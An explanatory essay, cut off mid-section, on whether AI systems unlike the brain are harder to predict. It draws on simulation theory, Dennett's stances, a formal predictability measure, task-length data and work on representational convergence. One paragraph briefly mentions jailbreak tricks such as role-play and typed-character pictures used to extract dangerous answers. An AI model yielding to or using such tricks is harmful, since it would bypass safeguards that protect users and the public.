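# Does engineering AI away from biological mechanisms make its behavior harder to predict?

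## What counts as copying biology, and what does it mean to predict an AI system?

Nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems today are artificial neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. Their general form is partly inspired by the nervous system, but their details are chosen mostly for speed and performance. Some researchers argue that the further AI engineering moves from biology, the harder it becomes to predict what a system will do, and especially where it will fail. Testing that argument requires distinguishing the several things that "copying biology" and "predicting a system" can mean.

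### Artificial networks and brains

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function (one whose output is not simply proportional to its input). The weights hold what the network has learned, and they are set by training, so nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows. During training, the network produces an output for an example, a loss function measures how far that output is from the target, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and moves on to further examples.

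Much of this came from neuroscience. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop. It traces the influence of neuroscience from McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron as a logical gate to convolutional networks, whose layered design for processing images follows Hubel and Wiesel's findings about the visual cortex. It also counts attention as a borrowing. Attention is the core mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

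Artificial neural networks resemble brains least in their learning rule. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that brains use backpropagation. The algorithm sends error signals backward through exact copies of the forward weights, whereas synapses generally carry signals one way. It also computes the error at each layer from the output of the entire network, and it keeps learning separate from use. Neuroscientists do not yet know precisely what rule brains use. Some differences from biology may matter less than they appear to. Etter reports that networks can still learn when the error signals travel back through fixed random weights. Networks in which each unit only excites or only inhibits others, as biological neurons do, can train as efficiently as ordinary ones if the inhibition keeps the signals in a standard range.

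The wiring also differs. Signals in current AI systems run mostly forward, from input to output, while the cortex has at least as many feedback connections as forward ones, according to Zador and colleagues. Only a small fraction of a brain's neurons fire at any moment, whereas a standard transformer uses all its weights at every step. Many recent models use only some of their weights at each step. For example, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open language model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights for each piece of text. Most deployed systems also stop learning when training ends, and most have no body. Zador and colleagues give the example of the word "heavy". A child has spent months picking things up before meeting the word, whereas a language model's representation of it (the pattern of internal activity that encodes the word) is based on which words occur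 together in text.

A language model is a network that predicts text. Its basic training task, next-token prediction, is to assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. To write, the program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Instella-MoE's developers first trained it on next-token prediction, using 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They then trained it further on selected material, on example responses, on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

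Large language models train on far more words than children receive. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, cite figures of 10 million to 100 million words for children in early development and often 1 trillion to 10 trillion for large language models, which is ten thousand to a million times as many. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) points out that this comparison can mislead, because people encounter language in a rich setting, while a text model gets only the words.

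### Three levels of comparison

The differences between an AI system and a brain are of several kinds, so listing them does not settle how unlike a brain the system is. The usual way to sort them comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982. Marr separated three levels for describing any system that processes information, and he illustrated them with a cash register. The computational level covers the task. The register has to add, because the total should not depend on the order of the items. The algorithmic level covers the symbols that stand for the numbers and the procedure for adding them, such as carrying a digit when a column passes nine. The implementation level covers the metal wheels or electronic circuits that carry out the procedure. An old mechanical register and a modern electronic one can perform exactly the same task while sharing no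 parts.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the same scheme to language models. Set beside a brain, a language model looks roughly like this:

| Level | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Staying alive, acting in a physical world, dealing with other people | Predicting text that people wrote, then producing responses that score well |
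| Algorithm and representation | Known only in part; psychologists infer it from reaction times, errors and judgments of similarity | Training produces it; researchers infer it from errors and from the network's internal activity |
| Physical implementation | Spiking cells and chemical synapses, on about 20 watts | Arithmetic on digital chips that keep memory and processing apart |

Language models and brains have almost nothing in common in the bottom row. In the top row, they are partly alike. A language model has no body to keep alive, but it is first trained to reproduce the regularities of human writing, which include human habits of thought. Later training weakens the resemblance somewhat, because a model can be rewarded for a correct answer without reaching it as a person would. The middle row has to be settled empirically, because engineers did not choose the algorithm and nobody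 can tell from the design whether it resembles the brain's.

An AI system can behave like a person even though its hardware is unlike a brain. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, estimated the probabilities of related events. The chance that something happens and the chance that it does not should add up to one. GPT-4's estimates systematically broke such rules, and they deviated in much the same way as human judgments do. Language models have also shown the well-known human bias of accepting an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable.

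The same model could fail in ways that no person would. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, probably because 30 appears more often in text. Models have improved enormously since, so these scores are out of date, but the researchers' method is still relevant. Before running the tests, they expected this kind of weakness because the model was trained on next-token prediction. That required a good description of what the training had optimized, but no resemblance between the model and a brain.

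In machine learning, the "algorithm" in Marr's scheme can mean two things. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) distinguishes analyses of the learning process, where the algorithm is the training method, such as backpropagation, from analyses of the trained network, where the algorithm is the procedure the weights carry out on an input. A training method with no counterpart in biology might still produce a network that represents the world much as a brain does. People who call AI unbrainlike often have the training and the chips in mind, but the trained network produces the behavior.

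Biomimetic design, which deliberately copies a biological mechanism, can also aim at any of the levels. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) sort proposals for safer AI this way. Working out which objectives the brain optimizes and giving them to a machine belongs to the task level. Building a model that reproduces the activity of a sensory system belongs to the algorithm and representation level, and simulating a whole brain in biophysical detail belongs to the implementation level. They doubt that any one level will be enough, because detailed simulation is probably many years away and would be very inefficient, while copying only the upper levels might leave out some detail that makes brains robust. "Closer to biology" therefore has no single meaning when we ask how it affects prediction. For example, a convolutional network copies a wiring pattern from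 the visual cortex but learns by a rule that the cortex probably does not use.

### Predictability as a relation

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) defines predictability as the extent to which one can anticipate the "validity" of an AI system's results, where validity is any measurable outcome that someone cares about, such as success or safety. How predictable a system is depends not only on the system but also on the situations it meets, the outcome in question, and who or what does the predicting.

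Their main illustration is a set of six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F, which all have the same average validity, 62.5%. The journeys vary in how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is, and the systems fail under different conditions. You can predict fairly well whether A will fail from how winding the road is, and whether B will fail from the fog. Predicting C and D requires both facts. The failures of E and F follow no simple function of winding and fog, and possibly no pattern at all.

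Someone who runs a large fleet and cares only about the yearly total has no reason to prefer one system to another. A passenger about to set out has a reason to prefer system B to system F, because with B they can check the weather and stay at home if it is wrong, while with F they know only the 62.5% figure.

Zhou and colleagues turn this into a formula for unpredictability, which they write as Q:

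Q(p, E, F_b) = min over p̂ in F_b of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

In words, unpredictability is the smallest average error that the best available predictor can achieve. The symbols stand for the following:

- i is an instance (here, one journey), s a system and u a user. E is the distribution from which these combinations come.
- V is validity, for example 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for a failure, and v is the value that actually occurs.
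- p gives the true probabilities of V in each case, and p̂ is a predictor's estimate of them.
- S is a scoring rule that penalizes bad forecasts. One common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.
- F_b is the family of predictors under consideration, limited by a budget b of data, computing power or input features.
- 𝔼 is the average over cases drawn from E and over the outcomes that follow.

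Suppose a forecaster knows only the average and gives every journey a 62.5% chance. The expected Brier score is then 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23, for each of the six systems. If the forecaster can also see one feature of the journey (b = 1), the achievable error drops for A and B. For C and D it doesn't drop much until b reaches 2, and for E and F it stays high as long as the forecaster can use only simple functions of those two features.

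Some of the error may be impossible to remove. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its average squared error is still 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this irreducible randomness from uncertainty that better information or a better model could remove. AI systems can have both, since many, including language models that sample tokens at random, do not always return the same answer to the same input.

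A low Q doesn't by itself make a system good. A car that crashes on every journey is perfectly predictable, as is one that never crashes. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for systems that combine high validity with low unpredictability, and they accept that a system can have one without the other.

### What to predict, when, and who does it

Predicting an AI system's exact output is different from predicting whether it will succeed. A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't need to predict each turn of the wheel, and someone who could predict every word of a language model's answer would have little need for the model. Researchers do sometimes measure simulatability, which is how accurately an observer can predict a model's output on a given input. Success can be easier or harder to predict than output. For example, if a program for sorting customer complaints always returns the same department,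 its output is completely predictable, but predicting when it is right requires knowing where each complaint belongs, which is the problem the program was meant to solve. Safety is a third target, because a car that does not set out in fog fails to complete the journey but remains safe.

Predicting an average is also different from predicting a single case, as the six cars show. Aggregate predictions of AI can be very accurate. Scaling laws relate a language model's average loss to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it, and developers use them to forecast how a model will perform before they build it. Most worries about unexpected failures concern single cases, such as whether the model will fail on a particular user's question. Predicting those takes instance-level prediction, which scaling laws don't provide.

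Prediction differs from explanation mainly in its timing. Zhou and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and they focus on whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not on whether anyone can explain it later. Explainable AI, a neighboring field, looks for what led a system to a decision, usually after the fact. Interpretability research tries to map the mechanism inside. It is possible to predict failures without either. Records linking one car's failures to fog would be enough reason to keep it off the road on foggy days, even if nobody had examined its internal workings. An engineer may also explain last week's crash completely and still not know which journey will go wrong next. An explanation helps with prediction when it applies to new cases, as the one based on next-token prediction did.

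An intermediate option is to check an output after the system produces it but before anyone uses it, as content filters do. This is easier than predicting the output because the filter can examine it directly. But if an agent sends payments or deletes files as it runs, the check may come too late, so a person who has to approve or stop the agent needs a forecast before it acts.

The choice of predictor probably causes the most confusion, and a claim that an AI system is unpredictable is incomplete unless it names the predictor. Zhou and colleagues distinguish people, the system's own estimate of its chances, and an external model, such as an assessor (a separate predictor that learns from past results when a system's answers are acceptable). A newcomer who relies on intuitions about other people is also a different predictor from a user with months of practice and feedback. In the formula,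 changing the predictor changes only F_b. For example, a statistical model with twenty features can easily predict a car's behavior even when its passenger can't.

### The claims inside the question

The idea that engineering away from biology makes AI harder to predict bundles together several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

- **Representation.** Networks that engineers did not model on the brain end up encoding the world differently from it, and the difference persists or grows as systems improve. If the representations converge anyway, the foreign learning rule and hardware may matter little.
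- **Behavior.** Likeness or unlikeness on the inside carries over to what systems do, and in particular to which items they get wrong. Two systems could encode images in similar ways and still fail on different ones.
- **Human forecasts.** People predict the successes and failures of AI systems poorly, and they do so because the systems are unlike people. Testing this takes a baseline, namely how well people predict one another on the same tasks.
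- **Remedy.** Copying more biology, at some stated level, makes a system easier to predict. The comparison has to hold performance steady, since a worse system can be more predictable simply by failing all the time.
- **Alternatives.** Nothing else does the job as well. If practice, statistics or another AI system can forecast failures without any resemblance to a brain, then moving away from biology costs the unaided user something and costs a well-equipped overseer much less.

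## Why might a system unlike the brain be harder for people to predict?

The idea that people forecast AI badly because it is unlike them depends on a view about how people forecast each other. Step by step, the argument is:

1. People predict one another partly by using their own minds as a model.
2. This works because human minds share a design.
3. An AI system with a different design does not match the model.
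4. People's intuitions about such a system will therefore often be wrong, most of all in unfamiliar cases, where they have no past behavior to go by.

The first three steps are premises and the fourth is the conclusion. The first half of the argument comes from psychology and the philosophy of mind, and the second half comes from writers on AI, who mostly take the first half for granted.

### Using one's own mind as a model

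Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe, want and will do "mindreading". According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced separately in 1986, people do much of this by using their own minds as if they were in the other person's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017) gives the example of a chess player who predicts an opponent's next move by imagining having the opponent's position and goals, deciding what to play, and attributing that decision to the opponent. The player can do this without any general knowledge of how chess players think.

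The main rival to simulation theory is theory-theory, which holds that people rely on a body of mostly unconscious knowledge about minds, for example that someone who wants a thing, and believes an action will get it, will normally take that action. An engineer could predict how an airplane will behave in bad weather in two similar ways, by applying aerodynamic theory to the plane's specifications or by building a model of the plane and testing it. Simulation theorists think people do something like the second with each other, using their own minds as the model.

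Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, argues for simulation mainly on grounds of efficiency. A brain that can already plan its own actions would waste resources by also storing a theory of how brains like it make plans. He compares simulation to video compression, in which software treats each frame as a copy of the last and records only the changes. Similarly, people start by assuming that the facts are the same for everyone and correct that assumption when a prediction fails. If a woman steps aside on a path, we think she did it because there was a puddle. We ask what she believed about the puddle only if something doesn't fit.

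As this default would lead us to expect, people tend to assume that others know what they themselves know, because setting aside one's own knowledge takes effort. Huntington's disease provides some further evidence. People with the disease, which can damage the capacity to feel disgust, also have trouble recognizing disgust in other people's faces, even when their eyesight and their knowledge about disgust are intact. They can still recognize it from other visual cues, which suggests that people have a second way of recognizing it. Most researchers now think that people use both simulation and theory, though nobody has established in what proportions.

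The second premise, that human minds share a design, came out of an objection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in 1987 that someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in the wind can imagine only what their knowledge of physics tells them. He asked why imagining another person's thoughts should be any different. Heal and another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, replied that you need a theory to simulate something radically different from you, such as a bridge, but can run the same process yourself if the target is similar in the relevant ways.

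Simulation therefore depends on the target being similar to the person simulating it, but people may not check for similarity first. A critic objected that simulators must at least assume that human beings are alike. Defenders replied that they need not, just as salt does not have to know chemistry to dissolve in water. If the defenders are right, people can simulate an unsuitable target without noticing that it is unsuitable. Someone could simulate a chatbot as readily as a colleague and discover the difference only when their predictions turn out wrong.

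Heal also sees a limit to simulation between people. If you know that someone wants sushi and believes that a certain restaurant delivers it, you can work out that they will call the restaurant. But you can't work out a drug's effect on their thoughts this way, because the drug doesn't act through reasons. Some AI failures look more like the effects of a drug. For example, GPT-4 had trouble with lists of 29 letters, probably because 29 is less common in text than 30, which nobody would discover by imagining themselves counting.

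### Minds with a different design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues for the third premise in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on Read the Sequences. He imagines a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot on it because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much in their basic design. Artificial minds could lie almost anywhere else, and two of them might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Yudkowsky argues that people who feel sure what an arbitrary mind would do have usually put themselves in its place, which generally gives them the wrong answer.

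He adds a counting argument. There are roughly two to the power of a trillion possible minds whose design fits into a trillion bits. A claim about all of them therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true.

The counting argument is a good reason to distrust statements about all minds, but it supports few conclusions about the systems that companies build. Developers train their models on human writing, so they aren't choosing at random from all possible minds. The argument is also a reason to distrust the claim that people can't predict any mind unlike their own, since that claim covers an enormous number of minds. Yudkowsky advises asking what follows from a particular mind's makeup.

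*The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same thinking to mechanisms. Someone who had seen human arms but never a robotic one might expect a robotic arm to bleed when cut. A neuron takes about a millisecond to reset after it fires. Transistors can operate about eight hundred million times faster, but someone who knew only brains might similarly conclude that any small computing element needs about a millisecond of rest. A footnote adds that some facts do carry over, since you can learn something about aerodynamics from a bird and about joints from a human arm.

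These examples show that facts about physical implementation transfer badly from one kind of machine to another. They are weaker evidence that facts about behavior do too. A robotic arm doesn't bleed, but it may pick up a cup much as a human arm does, and someone who only wants to predict whether the cup will end up on the shelf doesn't need to know whether the arm bleeds.

Another version of the argument is a dilemma about future AI with roughly human-level abilities, which either works internally like a person or doesn't. Working like a person here means sharing whatever produces human abilities, most of which nobody yet understands, and not traits such as anger or slowness at arithmetic. If the system does work like a person, its developers can enlarge it, copy it and let the copies share ideas, so its abilities may grow very fast. If it doesn't, people can't use their familiarity with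 human minds to understand what it is trying to do.

A system unlike the brain should be hardest for people to predict in unfamiliar situations. Users who have watched one for a year may have learned its habits, but only in the kinds of situation they have seen. They can't work out how those habits will change in a new kind of situation, because they don't share whatever produces them. With another person, they could at least ask themselves what they would do.

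The dilemma isn't conclusive. Real systems may be like people in some respects and unlike them in others. Some activities also constrain behavior whatever the mechanism behind it. For example, a valid mathematical proof has to follow the same rules whoever or whatever writes it.

### Strange mistakes and human text

For current systems, the argument is mostly about errors. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025) start by noting that people are fairly good at guessing when other people will go wrong. Human errors come at the edge of someone's knowledge, and they cluster, so one calculus mistake usually means more. They increase with tiredness and distraction, and people who make them often admit they don't know the subject. Institutions have built precautions around these patterns. Casinos rotate dealers, and hospital staff mark the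 correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterward.

Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make errors at seemingly random times, across all subjects, and with the same confidence as when they are right. A model that can explain what makes a product profitable might still be wrong about what money is. Of the six imaginary cars, people resemble the one that fails in fog, while language models resemble the one whose failures follow no visible pattern. Schneier and Sanders offer examples rather than measurements, and models have improved greatly since January 2025. The errors may also follow a pattern that people haven't noticed.

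One objection is that language models learn from human writing, so training may make them resemble people even though their mechanism does not. If so, the third premise fails for the systems most people use. There is some support for this objection. Models reproduce several human reasoning biases, and Schneier and Sanders themselves list oddities that are similar to human ones. A small change in the wording of a question can drastically change a model's answer, and pollsters see the same effect in people. Some of the tricks that make a model break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people. Other tricks would fool nobody, such as posing dangerous questions with pictures made of typed characters, which one group of researchers used to get answers from models.

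Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that human text records what people did but mostly leaves out the mental processes that led them to do it. They use "cognitive dark matter" to mean brain functions that shape behavior but are hard to infer from behavior alone, such as monitoring one's own work, changing strategy when the rules change, or coming up with a new explanation. Models that learn from text acquire these functions unreliably. This makes their abilities jagged, meaning the models do well on some tasks and fail on others that people judge similar or easier. People expect a system's abilities to go together as they do in humans, so their intuitions about how its behavior will carry over to other tasks are "dramatically off the mark".

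To show that an AI's failures can be strange as well as wrong, the researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) to write a web application for practicing three chess endgames, each with a checkmate available in one move. They ran the request ten times on each model, and none could do it reliably. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but their most common fault was an invalid endgame, such as a position with White to move and Black already in check. A novice programmer might struggle with the dragging but would at least check that the puzzles worked. When the researchers gave repeated feedback to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it kept using the same failing approach, even though the program had already imported a chess library that could have checked the positions. Newer models may well manage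 this task, as the researchers expected.

They also present a statistical comparison that includes newer models. If a system has the same probability *p* of getting each step right throughout a task of *n* steps, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. People do better than this on long tasks, partly because they notice their errors and recover.

The researchers used data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. They divided the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time by the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If the risk of failure is the same at every step, this ratio is about 0.32. A lower ratio means that the risk falls more steeply as the work goes on. The ratio is about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 in 2023 to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, and 0.04 for people.

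A system that completes half of all tasks of a certain length would complete about 6% of tasks four times as long if its risk of failure were constant. On the curves that the researchers derive from the ratios, current models would complete about 17% of the longer tasks and people about 32%. A manager who saw a model complete half of its day-long tasks and judged it as they would an employee would therefore expect too much of it on four-day tasks.

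The same data weaken the argument in one way. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the task length at which models succeed half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, yet the ratio stayed about the same. Anyone who knows the ratio can estimate success rates on longer tasks, even if they don't understand the mechanism and the model is nothing like a person. They can't use the ratio to predict which particular task the model will fail.

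*Cognitive Dark Matter* also explains jaggedness without blaming unbiological machinery. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola attribute it to gaps in the training data. They would add data about human thought and keep today's network designs and learning methods.

A system that partly resembles a person may even be harder to predict than one that doesn't resemble a person at all. People tend to treat a chatbot that writes like a person as if it were one, a mistake they don't make with a calculator.

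### Calculators, aircraft and alien life

Calculators and aircraft work nothing like brains, and people predict them very well. Departing from biology therefore can't be enough to make a system unpredictable. Dennett (1981) explains why in *True Believers*, where he describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances:

- From the physical stance, you use a thing's physical makeup and the laws of nature. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
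- From the design stance, you ignore the material and assume that the thing will do what its design is meant to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside.
- From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

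The design stance is enough to predict a calculator, and engineers add physics to predict an aircraft. A trained neural network is harder to predict this way because its developers know the training objective but have no diagram of what each part does. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues that once you know how a transistor works, you no longer need to compare it to a neuron, but that nobody understands the inside of a modern AI system in that way.

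Aircraft are therefore a counterexample to the simple version of the argument, but not to a more careful one. Moving AI away from biology means people can no longer use their own minds as a model for it, which matters most when they have no good theory to use instead.

The intentional stance is a more serious problem for the argument because it requires neither a shared mechanism nor knowledge of the design. Dennett (1971) introduced it in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess computer. The best chess computers were already too complex for their designers to predict from the program, so a human opponent did better to ask which move would be most rational. This rarely identifies a single move, but it rules out most of them. Dennett later wrote that in a typical position very many moves are legal and perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

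He then imagines a distant planet whose inhabitants are as different from humans as you like. If natural selection has shaped them, an observer can identify what helps and what threatens them, and predict that they will seek what helps and avoid what threatens. The observer only has to assume that they perceive, act and behave rationally, not that they share any human feelings or habits.

However, such predictions assume that the system works well and will do the sensible thing, so they don't show when it won't. Dennett says that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, and that weaknesses in a system's design also make predictions based on its goals fail. This matters a lot for AI because failures are what users most need to foresee.

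A system's goals can also be uncertain. The designers of a chess computer chose its goal, but people have to infer a language model's goals partly from its past behavior, and several goals may fit that behavior. According to *Grokking the intentional stance*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, an account of a system's beliefs and desires holds in new situations only if it reflects what actually causes the behavior, which requires assumptions about how the system thinks. People can predict behavior from goals without knowing the mechanism in familiar cases, but probably not in the unfamiliar cases that matter most to the argument.

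### When the system is simply better

Some unpredictability comes from ability alone. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. For example, if you could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves to build a program that played better than they did, though they could still predict that it would usually win.

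A second entry, *Vingean uncertainty*, distinguishes the two kinds of prediction using an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but your forecast of how the game will go is different. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder.

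A mind can be hard to predict even if it is built like ours. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes watching Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. He can only guess that either player will make the move that looks best to Yudkowsky himself, so his guesses don't distinguish the two, yet he still expects Kasparov to win. Kasparov's brain has the same basic design as everyone else's, so a difference in design can't be what makes his moves hard to predict. When an AI system proves a theorem by a route that no mathematician expected, a difference in design may not be the reason either.

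Vinge's principle explains surprising ways of succeeding, but people worry mostly about AI failing in surprising ways. Greater ability should make success easier to predict. If Deep Blue had sometimes given away its queen for nothing, its strength at chess would not have explained those mistakes.

The principle also has limits. In a very simple game such as tic-tac-toe, people already know the best play, so a stronger player can't surprise them. A narrow range of possible actions also limits surprise. As Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice can't imagine every move a chess program might make but knows that it won't knock over the board. People can rule out much less for an AI agent that can browse the web, send email and spend money.

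### What would count against the argument

Every step of the argument is at least partly empirical. Heal disagrees about the first, since she thinks it is true a priori, without any need for experiments, that simulation has a substantial role in how people understand one another. Even if she is right, how much people rely on it when they face a machine is a matter for observation. The following findings would count against each step:

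| Step | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| People use their own minds as a model | People who lack a capacity, such as feeling disgust, recognize and predict it in others as well as anyone does, and errors show no pull toward the forecaster's own knowledge or preferences |
| This works because human minds share a design | People predict those who think very differently from them as accurately as those who think alike |
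| AI systems with a different design do not match the model | Networks that nobody modeled on the brain come to encode the world as people do and fail on the same items |
| Intuition therefore fails, most of all in unfamiliar cases | People new to a system predict its results on new tasks about as well as they predict other people's |

Research on autism may offer a test of the argument's second step. One theory holds that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other partly because they think and communicate differently. If that is correct, such differences make prediction harder even within one species, as we would expect from the argument.

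The causal claim, that a system is harder to predict because it is unlike people, is the hardest part to test. People might also forecast an AI system poorly because it is more capable than they are, or because they have less experience with it than with other people. A fair comparison would need systems that perform equally well and forecasters who have had equal practice with each.

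## Do networks that were not modeled on the brain come to represent the world as it does?

People's own minds might still be a useful guide to an AI system if training gives it representations like the brain's without anyone copying them. Many researchers think training does this to some extent. Their estimates of how much depend heavily on how they measure it, and in 2026 several groups found that the best-known evidence was weaker than it looked.

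### How researchers measure likeness

A layer of a network encodes an image as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit. A brain scan also produces a list of numbers, one for each small block of tissue, or voxel. Researchers can't compare the two lists entry by entry, because no unit corresponds to a particular voxel. They mostly use one of three other methods.

With brains, the usual method is linear prediction. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, used it on DINOv3, a family of vision models from Meta. They took recordings of people looking at thousands of photographs and gave the same photographs to the model. They then looked for the weights W that best turn the model's activity X into the brain's responses Y:

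minimize ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second term penalizes large weights so that the fit doesn't just follow the noise in the recordings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used the weights to predict responses to photographs left out of the fitting, then correlated the predictions with the recorded responses.

Some of the recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The correlation averaged 0.09 over all voxels and reached 0.45 in the best one, where the model accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1.

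Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. Researchers compute how much the network's responses to each pair of images differ, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two sets of differences. A hundred images give 4,950 pairs to compare. If a dog and a wolf produce similar activity in both systems, and a truck produces very different activity in both, the correlation will be higher.

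The third method, mutual nearest neighbors, compares only which items are close together, not the size of the differences between them. Suppose that, for a photograph of a beagle, the five closest images in network A are a foxhound, a basset, a puppy, a terrier and a fox. In network B they are the foxhound, the basset, the puppy, a cat and a cow. The networks share three of the five neighbors, so the beagle's score is 0.6. The overall score is the average over all the images.

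Whether 0.6 is high depends on the number of images. If network B's neighbors were random, the expected score would be k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors and n is the number of images. With five neighbors and 101 images, the expected score is 5/100, or 0.05, and 0.6 is twelve times that. With five neighbors and 11 images, it is 0.5, so 0.6 is only slightly above chance.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) points out that each measure of representational similarity captures a different kind of correspondence and treats other differences as irrelevant. Two systems can therefore be alike on one measure but not on another.

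### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) began the present debate by arguing that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training objective and type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the world, and a network that learned from enough of either would recover the same structure behind them.

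The first test covered 78 vision models that differed in design, objective and training images. The models that did well on many visual tasks represented photographs in similar ways, while the weaker models differed more from one another.

In their second test, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then counted how many of each image's ten nearest neighbors were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbors. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, but the score only reached 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and a perfect match is 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

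Huh and colleagues also drew on earlier experiments in "model stitching". In these experiments, researchers join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between. If the hybrid works well, the second network can use the first one's representations. Such hybrids often work, even when the two networks learned from different sets of images. Huh and colleagues relied on earlier studies for the resemblance to brains and ran no new tests of it.

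### Why networks might converge without copying

Huh and colleagues suggest several causes, none of which requires imitating a brain. One is breadth of training, because each added task rules out some representations. Many are good enough for telling cats from dogs, but far fewer also work for judging distances, reading signs and recognizing faces. Size may also matter, because a small network may be unable to represent the best solution, while large networks of different designs can all come close to it. Training also tends to produce simple solutions, even though large networks could fit the same data in many complicated ways, and this narrows the range further.

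Brains and artificial networks face many of the same tasks. Human vision evolved to separate objects from their background and recognize them, and developers train vision models to do much the same. If only a few representations do this well, brains and networks could develop similar ones independently, as birds and bats did with wings.

Shared data could have the same effect, and Huh and colleagues work out the mathematics for an idealized case. Some networks learn by judging whether two things occurred close together. Training pushes the similarity that such a network assigns to two items, a and b, toward

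similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + constant

The fraction is how many times as often a occurs near b as it does in general. For example, if umbrellas appear in 5% of all scenes but in 20% of rainy ones, the fraction is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. If rain made no difference, the fraction would be 1 and the logarithm 0. Suppose that every event has exactly one photograph and one description. The fractions are then the same in pictures as in text, so a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text end up with the same similarities.

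For example, Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colors are to each other, once from how often the colors occur together in photographs and once from language models. Both methods gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive, in which orange lies between red and yellow.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that assuming one description per event is unrealistic. Words can't fully convey what it's like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a photograph can't convey a belief in freedom of speech. Systems that receive different information can't converge completely. A system with one narrow task might also do better with a shortcut that no general-purpose system would use. If this explanation is right, networks should resemble brains most where the two share tasks and data, as in recognizing everyday objects, and least where they don't, as in keeping a body alive.

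Some of the convergence may arise because developers have similar aims and equipment. They often try to match human performance, and they favor designs that run well on the available chips.

### How much of the convergence survives correction

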